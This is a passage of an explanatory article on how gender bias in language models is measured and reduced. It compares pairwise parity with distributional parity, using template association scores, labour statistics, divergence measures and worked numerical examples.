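# Distributional and Pairwise Parity as Targets for Reducing Gender Bias in Language Models

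## How gender associations in language models are measured

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next in a text or to fill a gap in it. Developers train the model on very large collections of text, and its probabilities reflect how the writers of that text used words. If writers mostly use "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers, a model trained on their writing will tend to do the same.

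Researchers define gender bias in language models in different ways. Some call a model biased when it associates male and female words with an occupation unequally. They aim for pairwise parity, where both words in each pair, such as "he" and "she", are associated with the occupation equally strongly. Others aim for distributional parity, where the proportions of women and men among the people a model writes about in an occupation match a target chosen beforehand, such as an even split or the proportions in the actual workforce.

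Both goals depend on a small set of measuring tools. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) reviewed 304 papers and found that researchers use evaluation metrics inconsistently and that most of the research treats gender as binary. The work described below shares this second limitation, partly because the labour statistics that researchers rely on also have only two gender categories.

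### Masked and autoregressive models

Masked models, of which BERT is the best known, predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. As *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains, a model given "___ is a programmer" assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, from "he" and "she" to unlikely words such as "purple". These probabilities add up to one.

Autoregressive models, such as Llama and the models behind today's chatbots, generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They assign each token a probability based only on the tokens before it. In "She works as a dental assistant", the model assigns a probability to "She" before the occupation appears, then to "works" given "She", and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence.

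A masked model does not directly give the probability of a sentence. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) therefore uses pseudo-likelihood, a common workaround that combines the probabilities the model gives each token when only that token is hidden.

### Templates and the association score

Researchers measure how a model associates gender with occupations using templates, short sentences with slots for a person and an occupation, such as "[person] works as a [occupation]". Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, wrote five templates and filled the slots with 18 gendered expressions and 60 occupations, producing 5,400 English sentences. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, adapted these templates and added a sixth, "[person] started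 a career as a [occupation]". They used 11 word pairs: he/she, man/woman, brother/sister, son/daughter, husband/wife, boyfriend/girlfriend, father/mother, uncle/aunt, dad/mom, grandpa/grandma and grandfather/grandmother.

The obvious reading would be to hide the person and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she". The trouble is that a model may favour "he" in almost any sentence, whatever the job. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, therefore divided out this general tendency. Their procedure has three steps:

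1. Hide the gendered word, leave the occupation visible, and read the word's probability.
2. Hide the occupation too, and read the probability again. This is the prior, the word's probability given only the shape of the sentence.
3. Divide the first number by the second and take the natural logarithm.

The result is the association score. A positive score means that the occupation makes the word more likely than it was before, and a negative score means that it makes the word less likely. Here is the calculation for "___ works as a dental assistant", with invented probabilities:

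| Word | Occupation visible | Occupation hidden (prior) | Ratio | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| she | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.69 |

The raw probabilities in the first column are equal, so they show no gender association. The scores differ by 1.10 because mentioning dental assistants doubled the probability of "she" and cut that of "he" by a third.

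Kurita and colleagues compared the corrected score on BERT with an older method, which compares the directions of the vectors that represent words inside a model. The corrected score showed a statistically significant association in all five categories of well-documented human bias, while the older method showed none. For a sense of scale, Bartl and colleagues measured average scores in BERT of 0.50 for female words and −0.68 for male words across twenty occupations that mostly women hold.

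Templates also have weaknesses. Every word in the sentence affects the probabilities, including words that are supposed to be neutral. Researchers shorten official job titles to fit the templates, which can make the titles ambiguous. Bartl and colleagues got an odd result for "taper", a drywall worker, and attributed it to the word's more common meaning. The method failed in German because job titles have masculine and feminine forms, which already indicate the person's gender. Average scores were about 2.1 for female words and 1.4 for male words, whether the jobs were held mostly by women, mostly by men or by an even mix.

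Shrestha and Srinivasan convert the scores into shares of men and women by undoing the logarithm, adding up the results separately for all male words and all female words across the templates, and dividing each sum by the total. For the single pair in the table, the sums are 0.67 and 2.00, which gives 25% men and 75% women. These shares measure how far the occupation shifts the balance, not how often the model would fill the gap with "he" or "she", since those rates are equal here. A model could therefore come out at exactly 50/50 while still producing "he" far more often.

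### The loss of a whole sentence

An autoregressive model cannot use the text on both sides of a gap to fill it, so Shrestha and Srinivasan give it the complete sentence and use the loss in place of the association score. The loss of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the loss of a sentence is usually the average over its tokens. A low loss means that the model gave the sentence a high probability, so the sign of the loss is reversed before the scores are converted into shares in the same way as above.

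This reading is cruder than the association score. It has no prior, so a general preference for "he" stays in the result. Averaging the loss over tokens also pulls the shares towards 50%. Suppose a model gives the "she" version of an eight-token sentence eight times the probability of the "he" version. The gap in average loss per token is only 0.26, which converts to 56% women and 44% men. A near-even result from sentence loss is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the two versions alike.

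Another method is to cut the sentence short and read the probabilities of the next word. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) did this for household objects, with openings such as "In the kitchen is usually a", and obtained the prior by putting a neutral expression where a masked model would have a gap. The same method would suit occupations, comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" after an opening like "The dental assistant was late because".

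### Counting women and men in generated text

The most direct approach is to count the genders in the text a model writes. This doesn't require probabilities, so it also works for commercial chatbots that return only text. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for a story about a fictional worker and gives the worker's education and occupation but not their gender, so the model has to assign one. The study then compares the share of each gender in the stories with labour statistics for 15 occupations.

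Counts are subject to sampling error. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), which counted men and women in the output of image generators, put the 95% margin of error at about ±9.8 percentage points for 100 images per occupation. This applies to shares near 50%; at 92%, the margin is about ±5 points. Larger samples reduce this error. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) collected 10,000 invented personas from each of 12 models, but they were spread over many occupations, so the sample for any one occupation is much smaller.

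The meaning of a count also depends on the denominator of the percentage and on how the software picks words. The main charts in *When LLMs Imagine People* give the share of female personas who work in, say, healthcare, but only the share of healthcare workers who are female fits the definition of distributional parity. If a model gives "she" a probability of 60% and the software always picks the most probable word, the count will show 100% women.

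### The US labour table

Most of this research takes its real-world gender shares from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes a yearly table of employed people by detailed occupation and sex. The 2025 table lists 287,000 dental assistants, 91.8% of them women, in a workforce that is 47.1% female overall. Dental assistants will be the running example, with their shares rounded to 92% women and 8% men.

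The figures are estimates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey*, which the Census Bureau conducts every month. The National Center for Education Statistics describes the survey's sample as about 50,000 to 60,000 dwellings, with one adult answering for everyone in the household. Estimates for small occupations are therefore less reliable. The table omits percentages where the base is under 50,000 people, and it lists 0.0% women among 121,000 brickmasons and related workers, although some women in the United States do this work. The 2025 averages also exclude October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection, so they are not strictly comparable with other years.

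Matching a prompt to a row of the table takes judgment too. "Cleaner" could mean janitors and building cleaners, who are 36.2% women, or maids and housekeeping cleaners, who are 86.4% women. Choosing one row or blending the two can change the real-world figure by up to 50 points.

### Two measures of distance

Mean absolute error (MAE) is a simple way to express the distance between a model's gender shares and a set of reference shares as one number. It is the average size of the gap for each gender, ignoring the sign. If a model outputs 50% women and 50% men for dental assistants and the reference is 92% women and 8% men, both gaps are 0.42, so the MAE is 0.42. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports its results as MAE.

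The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs the gaps differently. For each gender, divide the reference share by the model's share, take the natural logarithm, and multiply by the reference share; then add the results. In the example:

0.92 × ln(0.92 / 0.50) + 0.08 × ln(0.08 / 0.50) = 0.56 − 0.15 = 0.41

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so with 50/50 as the reference and 92/8 as the model's output, it is 0.61 instead of 0.41. Shrestha and Srinivasan divide the sum by two, which would turn the 0.41 into 0.21, and average the results over all occupations to get a model's bias score.

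KL divergence and MAE can disagree sharply about the same model, as three possible outputs for dental assistants show:

| Model's output (women/men) | MAE against 92/8 | KL divergence from 92/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 84/16 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 100/0 | 0.08 | infinite |

The last two outputs are equally good by MAE. KL divergence, however, treats the complete absence of men as an infinite error, because the reference includes men in the job. This is a problem for counts, since a run of 100 stories may contain no men by chance. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) avoids this problem by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded variant of KL divergence, and by accounting statistically for the limited number of stories.

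### The measure and the target

None of these tools determines which value counts as unbiased. The model that outputs 50/50 for dental assistants has an MAE of 0.42 against the labour table and zero against equal shares. The measure is a way of reading the model, while the target is the value someone wants that reading to have, and disputes about the two are easy to confuse.

*Who Should Be Generated?* scores one fixed set of US stories from six models against three references: equal shares, shares derived from the US population, and the 2025 occupational shares. Stories in which every nurse is a woman can be much closer to the occupational reference than to the population one. Stories in which every engineer is a woman can be closer to the population reference, even though the characters in the occupation are all women in both cases.

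The association score can also be judged against either parity target. Under pairwise parity, the gap between "he" and "she" should be zero. Bartl and colleagues also compared BERT's scores with the labour table. In a group of twenty occupations where women hold about half the jobs, the scores should be roughly equal under either target, but male words averaged 0.05 and female words −0.35.

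## Pairwise parity: equal association for each pair of words

Pairwise parity has an exact form. If S(w, r) stands for the association score of word w with occupation r, a language model meets the target when:

S(f, r) = S(m, r), for every occupation r and every pair of a female word f and a male word m

Shrestha and Srinivasan use the term "pairwise parity" for what earlier research on gender bias tried to enforce. Writing out the logarithms in the score gives a second way to read the condition:

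S(f, r) − S(m, r) = ln [P(f | r) / P(m | r)] − ln [P(f) / P(m)]

Here P(f | r) is the female word's probability with the occupation visible, and P(f) is its prior probability, with the occupation hidden. The difference is zero when revealing the occupation leaves the odds between the two words unchanged. In the invented example for dental assistants, the odds of "she" against "he" were 1 to 3 with the occupation hidden and 1 to 1 with it visible. Pairwise parity would require odds of 1 to 3 for dental assistants, engineers, nurses and every other occupation placed in that sentence.

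Models almost never produce exactly equal numbers, so researchers either report the size of the gap or allow a tolerance. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. They counted a model as neutral on a pair if it made neither sentence more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

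### The equalize step in word embeddings

The idea predates today's language models. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) applied it to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector. Words used in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions. The embedding in the study had 300 numbers per word and came from Google News articles. Simple arithmetic on its vectors solves analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", but it also produces the analogy in the paper's title.

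Their correction starts from vectors of length one and has three steps:

1. **Identify the gender direction.** Take ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtract one vector from the other in each, and find the single direction that accounts for most of the variation in these differences.
2. **Neutralize.** Remove the part of each gender-neutral word's vector that lies along the gender direction, then stretch the vector back to length one. Occupation words belong to this group.
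3. **Equalize.** For each gendered pair, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", replace everything outside the gender direction with the average of the two words. Then place the two words at equal distances on opposite sides of zero along the gender direction, so that each vector again has length one.

If g is the gender direction and ν is the part of the pair's average that lies outside it, the two new vectors are ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g. They are mirror images of each other. An invented embedding with only three numbers per word shows the effect:

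| Word | Gender | Old age | Childcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| grandmother, before | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| grandfather, before | −0.28 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| grandmother, after | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| grandfather, after | −0.50 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The similarity between two words is the dot product of their vectors, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. If "babysit", once neutralized, lies entirely along the childcare axis, its similarity is 0.48 to "grandmother" and 0.27 to "grandfather" before equalizing, and 0.37 to both afterwards. Any neutralized word is equally similar to both equalized words, because their vectors differ only along the gender direction, where a neutralized word has no component. Both steps are necessary. If "babysit" kept a gender component of 0.10, its similarities to the two equalized words would still differ by 0.10.

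Bolukbasi and colleagues asked US crowd workers to judge 150 analogies that the embedding generated for "she" and "he". A majority of the ten judges saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the correction and in 6% after it. For the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to X", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the corrected one returned "physician". Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

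### From embeddings to language models

This correction cannot be applied directly to a model like BERT, where the vector for "nurse" depends on the rest of the sentence. Researchers therefore trained the model further to change its behaviour.

Bartl and colleagues used GAP, a collection of 4,454 Wikipedia passages containing names and pronouns. They swapped the gender of the words for people, including first names, and trained BERT on the result for three passes. These are the average association scores before and after:

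| Occupations held | Female words | Male words | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly by men | −0.83 → 0.13 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| mostly by women | 0.50 → 0.36 | −0.68 → −0.14 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| about evenly | −0.35 → 0.20 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The gaps are easier to interpret as odds. Revealing an occupation that mostly women hold typically multiplied the odds of the female word by about 3.3 before the training and still by about 1.6 afterwards. The correction worked much better for occupations that mostly men hold, almost entirely because the scores of female words rose.

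In the evenly split occupations, the gap also changed direction, and female words ended up with the stronger association. Bartl and colleagues suggest that the swapped text may have contained slightly more female names and pronouns than male ones. Measuring only the size of the gap would miss this reversal.

Each average covers 900 sentences and nine different words. A small average gap is therefore a weaker condition than pairwise parity, because a pair that leans female can cancel out one that leans male. Associations also varied widely among the occupations within a group. Before training, "nurse", "receptionist" and "secretary" had strong associations, while "dental hygienist" and "billing clerk" had very weak ones for both genders, although women held at least 88% of the jobs in all five occupations.

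*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) repeated the original measurement with stricter statistics and still found medium to large effects in all three groups of occupations, so the original gaps were not just a result of the method used. The same analysis found only small effects for another list of 104 nouns, which mixed occupations such as "chef" with words such as "customer" and "patient". A model's measured bias therefore depends partly on which words the researcher picks.

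Guo, Yang and Abbasi (2022), in *Auto-Debias*, did without a training corpus. They also reversed the direction of the test. Instead of showing the model an occupation and comparing "he" with "she", they showed it "he" or "she" and compared the words it predicted for a gap, as in "she has a job as ___". The two tests are closely related. If a model's probabilities were all consistent with one another, Bayes' rule would give:

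S(f, r) − S(m, r) = ln [P(r | f) / P(r | m)]

Equal association scores would then mean that the model predicts "nurse" equally often after "she" and "he". But a masked model makes each prediction separately, and its predictions may be inconsistent, so passing one test does not guarantee passing the other.

Auto-Debias first builds short prompts from 5,000 common words and keeps those for which the model's predictions after male and female words differ most. This search produces 500 prompts of up to five words, many of them ungrammatical, such as "former united choice for". Auto-Debias then trains the model to shrink those differences. The training penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions for the two words in each pair, calculated over a list of stereotyped words.

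Guo and colleagues tested the debiased models on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model should rate the more stereotyped sentence as likelier in 50% of pairs. Debiasing lowered this rate from 57.6% to 54.9% for BERT and from 55.0% to 49.8% for RoBERTa, a related model. For ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, the rate fell from 56.9% to 47.9%, slightly past the target. The models mostly kept their general language ability, but RoBERTa's score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.52 to 0.46. Training for longer brought one bias measure close to zero but damaged the model's language ability.

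These methods are now mainly of historical interest because they were built for masked models far smaller than current chatbots. Shrestha and Srinivasan describe newer methods that add special layers to a model, train only selected parts of it or add a fairness penalty to its training. One of these, AttenD, equalizes how much attention a model gives to the two words in a pair, but it makes the model much worse at language modelling. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) reports that researchers are also turning to methods that avoid expensive training data. Some erase a concept from a model's internal representations, and others switch off individual neurons, the model's small computing units.

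### The case for pairwise parity

Pairwise parity has the practical advantage of needing no outside data. A researcher can apply it to an occupation too small for the US labour table, to a newly invented job or to a country without good statistics. The researcher does not have to decide whether a "cleaner" is a janitor or a housekeeper, and the target does not change when new figures come out.

Pairwise parity needs word lists, and compiling them takes judgment. Bolukbasi and colleagues started with 218 words that are gendered by definition, used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449, and treated the rest of the vocabulary as neutral. They acknowledged that the choice is partly subjective. For example, "nursing" is neutral as the name of a profession but not when it means breastfeeding, and "rabbi" is neutral only in some Jewish communities. Guo and colleagues found that good lists are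 hard to obtain and depend on the application. Still, people can agree on a list of gendered words much more easily than on the right share of women in each occupation.

Pairwise parity also applies to individual words. Suppose a model's scores for an occupation favour "she" over "he" by 0.6 and "brother" over "sister" by 0.6. The average gap is zero, but a user who writes about a brother and sister will get different results from one who uses pronouns. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a difference specific to one pair in their embedding, where "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", by more than the general difference between female and male words could explain.

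The main argument of principle for pairwise parity is based on what words mean. Linguists distinguish lexical gender, which is part of a word's definition, from social gender, which comes from stereotypes. "Sister" has lexical gender, while "nurse" has only social gender, because nothing in its definition excludes men. On this view, a model should not infer a person's gender from an occupation word, however many women or men do the job.

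Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrated the harm with a search engine. In their example, someone searches for computer science doctoral students at a university, and two students have web pages that are identical except for the names Mary and John. If the search engine uses an embedding that places computing terms closer to male names, it will rank John's page higher. Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that gender associations might provide useful statistics for some applications, but they recommended neutrality as the default because software might amplify stereotypes.

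The argument from meaning shows that "nurse" does not mean "female nurse", but not that a reader who knows nothing else about a nurse should think a man as likely as a woman. Someone can know that men can be dental assistants and still expect the next one to be a woman. A language model's probabilities are closer to guesses about what comes next than to definitions.

### Stereotypes that survive equalizing

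Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that corrections of this kind mostly hide bias. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original Google News embedding, leaving out words gendered by definition. They then clustered the words into two groups using only the vectors from the corrected embedding. The groups matched the original gender leanings of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction and about 50% expected by chance.

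In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and asked it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98.3% before the correction and 88.9% after. A different method, which trains an embedding from scratch to keep gender in a single number, did even worse: the classifier still predicted 96.5% of the leanings correctly.

This happens because the correction changes the distance between "nurse" and "she", but hardly changes the distances between "nurse" and "receptionist", "caregiver" or "teacher". Stereotypically female words therefore stay together. Gonen and Goldberg considered the links between such words more dangerous than their link to "she". A program that screens résumés could learn from stereotyped words in past applications to prefer men, even without data on candidates' gender.

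Some of this clustering is legitimate. "Bra" and "breastfeeding", which were among the most female words in the experiment, are related by subject. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which are both associated with men but are also related for good reasons. They had also described the problem, which they called "indirect bias", and reported some improvement in examples, but they had no way to measure how much of it remained overall.

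Subject matter is a less convincing explanation for the results on occupations. Gonen and Goldberg counted the male-leaning words among each occupation's nearest neighbours and compared this count with the occupation's original bias. The correlation was 0.75 before the correction and still 0.61 after it.

Their experiments used fixed embeddings, so the percentages do not apply to current language models. The underlying problem still applies, because pairwise parity constrains only the links between occupations and gendered words. A model could satisfy pairwise parity exactly and still treat "receptionist" and "caregiver" as similar jobs suited to the same kind of person.

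### Words whose meaning includes gender

Equalizing can also remove information that a model needs. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite the phrase "to grandfather a regulation", which means to exempt existing cases from a new rule. English has no matching use of "grandmother", so a model should prefer "grandfather" in this phrase, and equalizing the pair removes that preference. They also proposed a softer correction that keeps more of the original distances, but it removed less bias.

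A larger concern is that some sentences call for one gendered word over another. In "The woman said that ___ was late", a model should prefer "she". Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, call this factual gender information and distinguish it from gender bias, the correlation between a neutral word and a gender. They looked for the two signals separately inside language models and designed a filter to reduce the bias in occupation names while keeping the factual signal.

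Veloso and Schütze show how hard it is to separate the two. They switched off the 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to stereotyped predictions. On stereotyped prompts, such as "The nurse identifies as ___", the average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, which a benchmark containing only such prompts would have counted as a success. On factual prompts, such as "The sister identifies as ___", the probability of the correct answer also fell, from 91% to 80%. The original model ranked the correct answer highest on every factual prompt, but the altered model ranked a wrong or neutral answer highest on about 10% of them.

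This problem lies more in the debiasing methods than in pairwise parity itself. Pairwise parity, as defined above, applies only to occupation words, so a model can satisfy it and still follow "woman" with "she". In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil edit a trained model to reduce stereotypes while preserving factual gender. But Veloso and Schütze found that, in the models they studied, many of the same internal components handle both stereotype prompts and factual gender prompts. Any method that enforces pairwise parity therefore needs a separate test of whether it preserves factual gender.

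### Whether the scores predict behaviour in use

People rarely ask a chatbot to fill a gap in "___ works as a dental assistant", so the association score matters only if it predicts what a model does in ordinary tasks. Kurita and colleagues found encouraging evidence for this in BERT, whose gender bias in pronoun resolution (working out which person a pronoun refers to) correlated highly with their measure. However, this evidence covers only one task and one early model, and the task is close to the original test, since both concern how a model connects pronouns with the words around them.

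However, bias measures often disagree with each other. When Veloso and Schütze switched off the 50 neurons in Llama, the stereotyped answers on their own benchmark became about 21 percentage points less likely. On StereoSet, an older benchmark of stereotyped sentences, the drop was under 3 points and not statistically significant. A developer cannot assume that a change with so little effect on a second stereotype test will have an effect in a product. It is still unknown whether low association scores lead to fairer behaviour in use.

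Some bias does not show up in scores for occupations. Belem and colleagues tested 28 models on sentences with no stereotyped content, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and its "she" version. They used word counts from a large training collection to exclude words that occur much more often near one pronoun than near the other. Even with the tolerance described earlier, the models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentence pairs. In the example, 22 of the 28 models gave the male version a higher probability.

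The association score divides out this general preference, so a model can reach perfect pairwise parity and still keep that preference. With the prior odds from the dental assistant example, such a model would fill the gap with "he" three times as often as with "she", even though 92% of dental assistants are women.

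## Distributional parity: matching a reference distribution

Distributional parity sets a target for the people in a model's output instead of for pairs of words:

P(g | r) = P\*(g | r), for every occupation r and each gender g

P(g | r) is the share of gender g among the people the model writes about in occupation r, and P\*(g | r) is that gender's share in the chosen reference distribution. Bias is the distance between the two. Shrestha and Srinivasan proposed this definition to cover two views they found in the literature. Computer scientists usually count any difference between the genders as bias, while psychologists, according to the paper, regard a difference that mirrors the real world as accurate.

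Similar ideas had appeared before. *Hurtful Words* (2020) applied the association score to language models for clinical text, where many conditions are more common in one sex. Unequal scores therefore do not prove unintended bias, so the study also looked at published disease rates and the patients in its own hospital records. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) compared ten English, French and Norwegian models with both normative and descriptive distributions of occupations, using official statistics from four countries. For image generators, *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) also equates fairness with how closely the output matches an explicit target.

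An evaluator can measure how far a model is from a distribution without holding that the model should match it. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, compare models with real-world data but call the comparison purely descriptive, because the data may reflect social inequities. *Who Should Be Generated?* uses the word "target" only for a distribution that an evaluator adopts as the standard for a stated use.

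The choice of reference distribution can determine whether a model is judged to produce too many women or too few. *Who Should Be Generated?* asked each of six models 30 times for a character who was a chief executive in the United States, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual chief executives and 49.8% of the resident population, and an equal split would make them 50%. These models produced too many women by all three standards, but a model that produced 42% women would have too many by the first and too few by the other two.

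### The KL bias score

Shrestha and Srinivasan reduce the definition to a single number in four steps. The first two express the earlier conversion from scores to shares in symbols. S(a, r, t) is the association score of gendered word a with occupation r in template t.

1. **Add up the scores.** For each gender, sum over all templates and words: W(g, r) = Σₜ Σₐ exp S(a, r, t).
2. **Convert the sums into shares.** Q(g | r) = W(g, r) / [W(female, r) + W(male, r)].
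3. **Compare with the reference.** Calculate half the KL divergence: D(r) = ½ Σ₉ P\*(g | r) ln [P\*(g | r) / Q(g | r)], where the sum runs over the two genders.
4. **Average over occupations.** The bias score is the mean of D(r) over all occupations in the test.

Q is an estimate of the model's output distribution and can differ a good deal from what the model writes, for reasons discussed below.

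Suppose the test covers only two occupations. The estimate for dental assistants is 75% women, as in the earlier invented example, and the estimate for chief executives is an even split:

| Occupation | Estimate (women/men) | Real-world reference | D, real-world reference | D, equal reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dental assistant | 75/25 | 92/8 | 0.048 | 0.072 |
| chief executive | 50/50 | 33/67 | 0.029 | 0 |
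| **Bias score** | | | **0.039** | **0.036** |

The two bias scores are almost the same, but they come from different errors. Against the real-world reference, the model underrepresents women among dental assistants and overrepresents them among chief executives. Against the equal reference, its only error is overrepresenting women among dental assistants. The bias score is never negative, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out, but it also doesn't show their direction.

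Halving the divergence does not change which model scores better, but a reader has to double the score before comparing it with an ordinary KL divergence. Shrestha and Srinivasan also use the score as a training loss, and in a trial with 60 occupations they found that the halved version needed less training to reach similar results.

The average gives every occupation the same weight, however many people work in it. Shrestha and Srinivasan used 225 occupations with at least 50,000 workers each: 90 in which women hold at most 30% of the jobs, 90 in which they hold at least 70%, and 45 in which they hold between 45% and 55%. They report results for each group as well as the overall average. Their selection leaves out moderately lopsided occupations, such as one with 33% women.

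### How the two targets are related

Pairwise parity implies equal shares in this calculation. If each female word has the same association score as its male partner in every template, adding up all 11 pairs over all templates gives the same total for women and men, so Q is 50/50 for every occupation. The proof depends on every word having a partner, because an extra female word would make the female total larger even if all the pairs were equal.

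The reverse is not true. Here is a counterexample with two pairs and one template, where each number is a word's ratio, the score before taking the logarithm:

| Pair | Male word | Female word |
|---|---|---|
| he / she | 3 | 1 |
| brother / sister | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **4** | **4** |

The shares are exactly 50/50, so the bias score against the equal reference is zero. But the occupation triples the probabilities of "he" and "sister" and leaves those of "she" and "brother" unchanged, so the he/she and brother/sister pairs both violate pairwise parity. Pairwise parity is therefore the stricter condition, and Shrestha and Srinivasan describe their approach as coarser.

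Bartl and colleagues' group averages could at best show an average score gap of zero, which is a different condition again. If the numbers were 4 for "he" and 1 for "she", and 0.5 for "brother" and 2 for "sister", the score gaps would be 1.39 in favour of the male word in the first pair and 1.39 in favour of the female word in the second, so they would average to zero. But the totals would be 4.5 for men and 3 for women, giving shares of 60% and 40%. Averaging logarithms and adding up ratios can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a model is balanced.

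Pairwise parity forces the shares to 50/50, so a model that satisfies it cannot match any unequal reference. For dental assistants, such a model has a fixed error of 0.21 against the labour table. To match the table's 92/8 split, the female total must be 11.5 times the male total. This requires at least one pair and template in which the female word's ratio is at least 11.5 times its partner's, a score gap of at least 2.44.

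Bartl and colleagues measured a much smaller gap in BERT for occupations that mostly women hold, averaging 1.18. If every pair had exactly that gap, the estimate would be about 76% women. Under pairwise parity, the gap is a bias that training should remove, but matching the real-world reference for an occupation like dental assistant would require training to widen it.

### Equal scores with unequal output

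Equal scores do not guarantee equal output, because a general preference for "he" cancels out in the association score. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" a probability of 0.3, whether the occupation is visible or hidden. Both scores are zero and the shares are 50/50, but the model writes "he" twice as often as "she".

This affects the shares that Shrestha and Srinivasan calculate for masked models. With a single pair of words in a single template, the exact relation is:

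odds in the output = prior odds × odds in the corrected shares

In the dental assistant example, the prior odds of "she" against "he" were 1 to 3. If training brought the corrected shares to 92% women and 8% men, the bias score against the labour table would be zero. But the odds in the output would be 11.5 divided by 3, or about 3.8 to 1, so the model would produce "she" only 79% of the time. Producing it 92% of the time would require a corrected share of 97% women, which would raise the bias score above zero.

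The relationship between the two targets also changes if researchers count genders in the output. Pairwise parity keeps the odds at their prior value, so a model with prior odds of 2 to 1 for "he" would write "he" 67% of the time for both nurses and engineers. A model that satisfies pairwise parity therefore cannot match a reference that varies by occupation, and it produces an equal split only if its prior odds are even.

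Comparing a model's corrected shares with the uncorrected labour table is still a reasonable test of whether an occupation shifts the model's gender probabilities by the right amount, because the same correction would barely change the table. For dental assistants, dividing women's 91.8% share by their 47.1% share of the whole workforce, and doing the same for men, gives a corrected share of 92.6% women. The change is small because the workforce is close to evenly split. The comparison cannot show whether the model's stories contain the right proportion of women.

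Rare words can also distort the estimate, because the sum gives "grandma" the same weight as "she", which is far more common in text. If all the ratios for the 11 pairs are 1, except that "grandma" has a ratio of 12, the female total is 22 and the male total is 11. That one word moves the estimate from 50% to 67% women.

Such jumps can happen because models estimate the probabilities of rare words badly. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* tried the same correction but dropped it, partly because tiny priors made the ratios for rare words so large that they dominated the others. In their comparison with human biases, Kurita and colleagues used only common words such as "he" and "she", which avoided large swings in the probabilities.

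### Shares per occupation and overall shares

Distributional parity applies to each occupation separately. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about nurses and 100 about engineers, and every nurse is a woman and every engineer is a man. Half of all the characters are women, but the model is as far as possible from an equal split in both occupations.

The overall share of women is the average of the shares in each occupation, weighted by how often users ask about it. If every occupation has an equal split, the overall share is 50% whatever users ask for. If a model matches the labour table exactly, the overall share depends on their requests. It would be 62.5% if half of the model's stories were about dental assistants and half about chief executives, and it would match the workforce's 47.1% if users asked about occupations in proportion to the number of people who work in them. An audit that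 compares all the characters in a product with the whole workforce therefore partly measures which occupations users ask about.

Some methods control only the overall share. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) lets a developer require that 50% of all outputs mention a female character, while changing the original model as little as possible. The method uses a feature that equals 1 if a text mentions a female character and 0 otherwise, and requires its average over all possible outputs to be 0.5. The model in the example with nurses and engineers would meet this requirement. Ruling out that model would take a separate requirement for each occupation.

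Averages of signed errors have the same weakness. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, gives each occupation a negative score if it leans male and a positive score if it leans female. As the paper points out, the average can be zero even if every occupation leans heavily male or female. Averaging the absolute values avoids this.

A signed average is still useful for detecting a general shift. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, subtracted the real-world share of men from the share in generated stories for each of 106 occupations. The average for GPT-4o was −0.19, meaning the share of men was 19 percentage points too low. The same average could come from an equal shift in every occupation or from extreme shifts in a few. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, found that women were only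 modestly over-represented on average across four models, although two of them gave every person in the typical occupation the same gender.

### A property of many outputs

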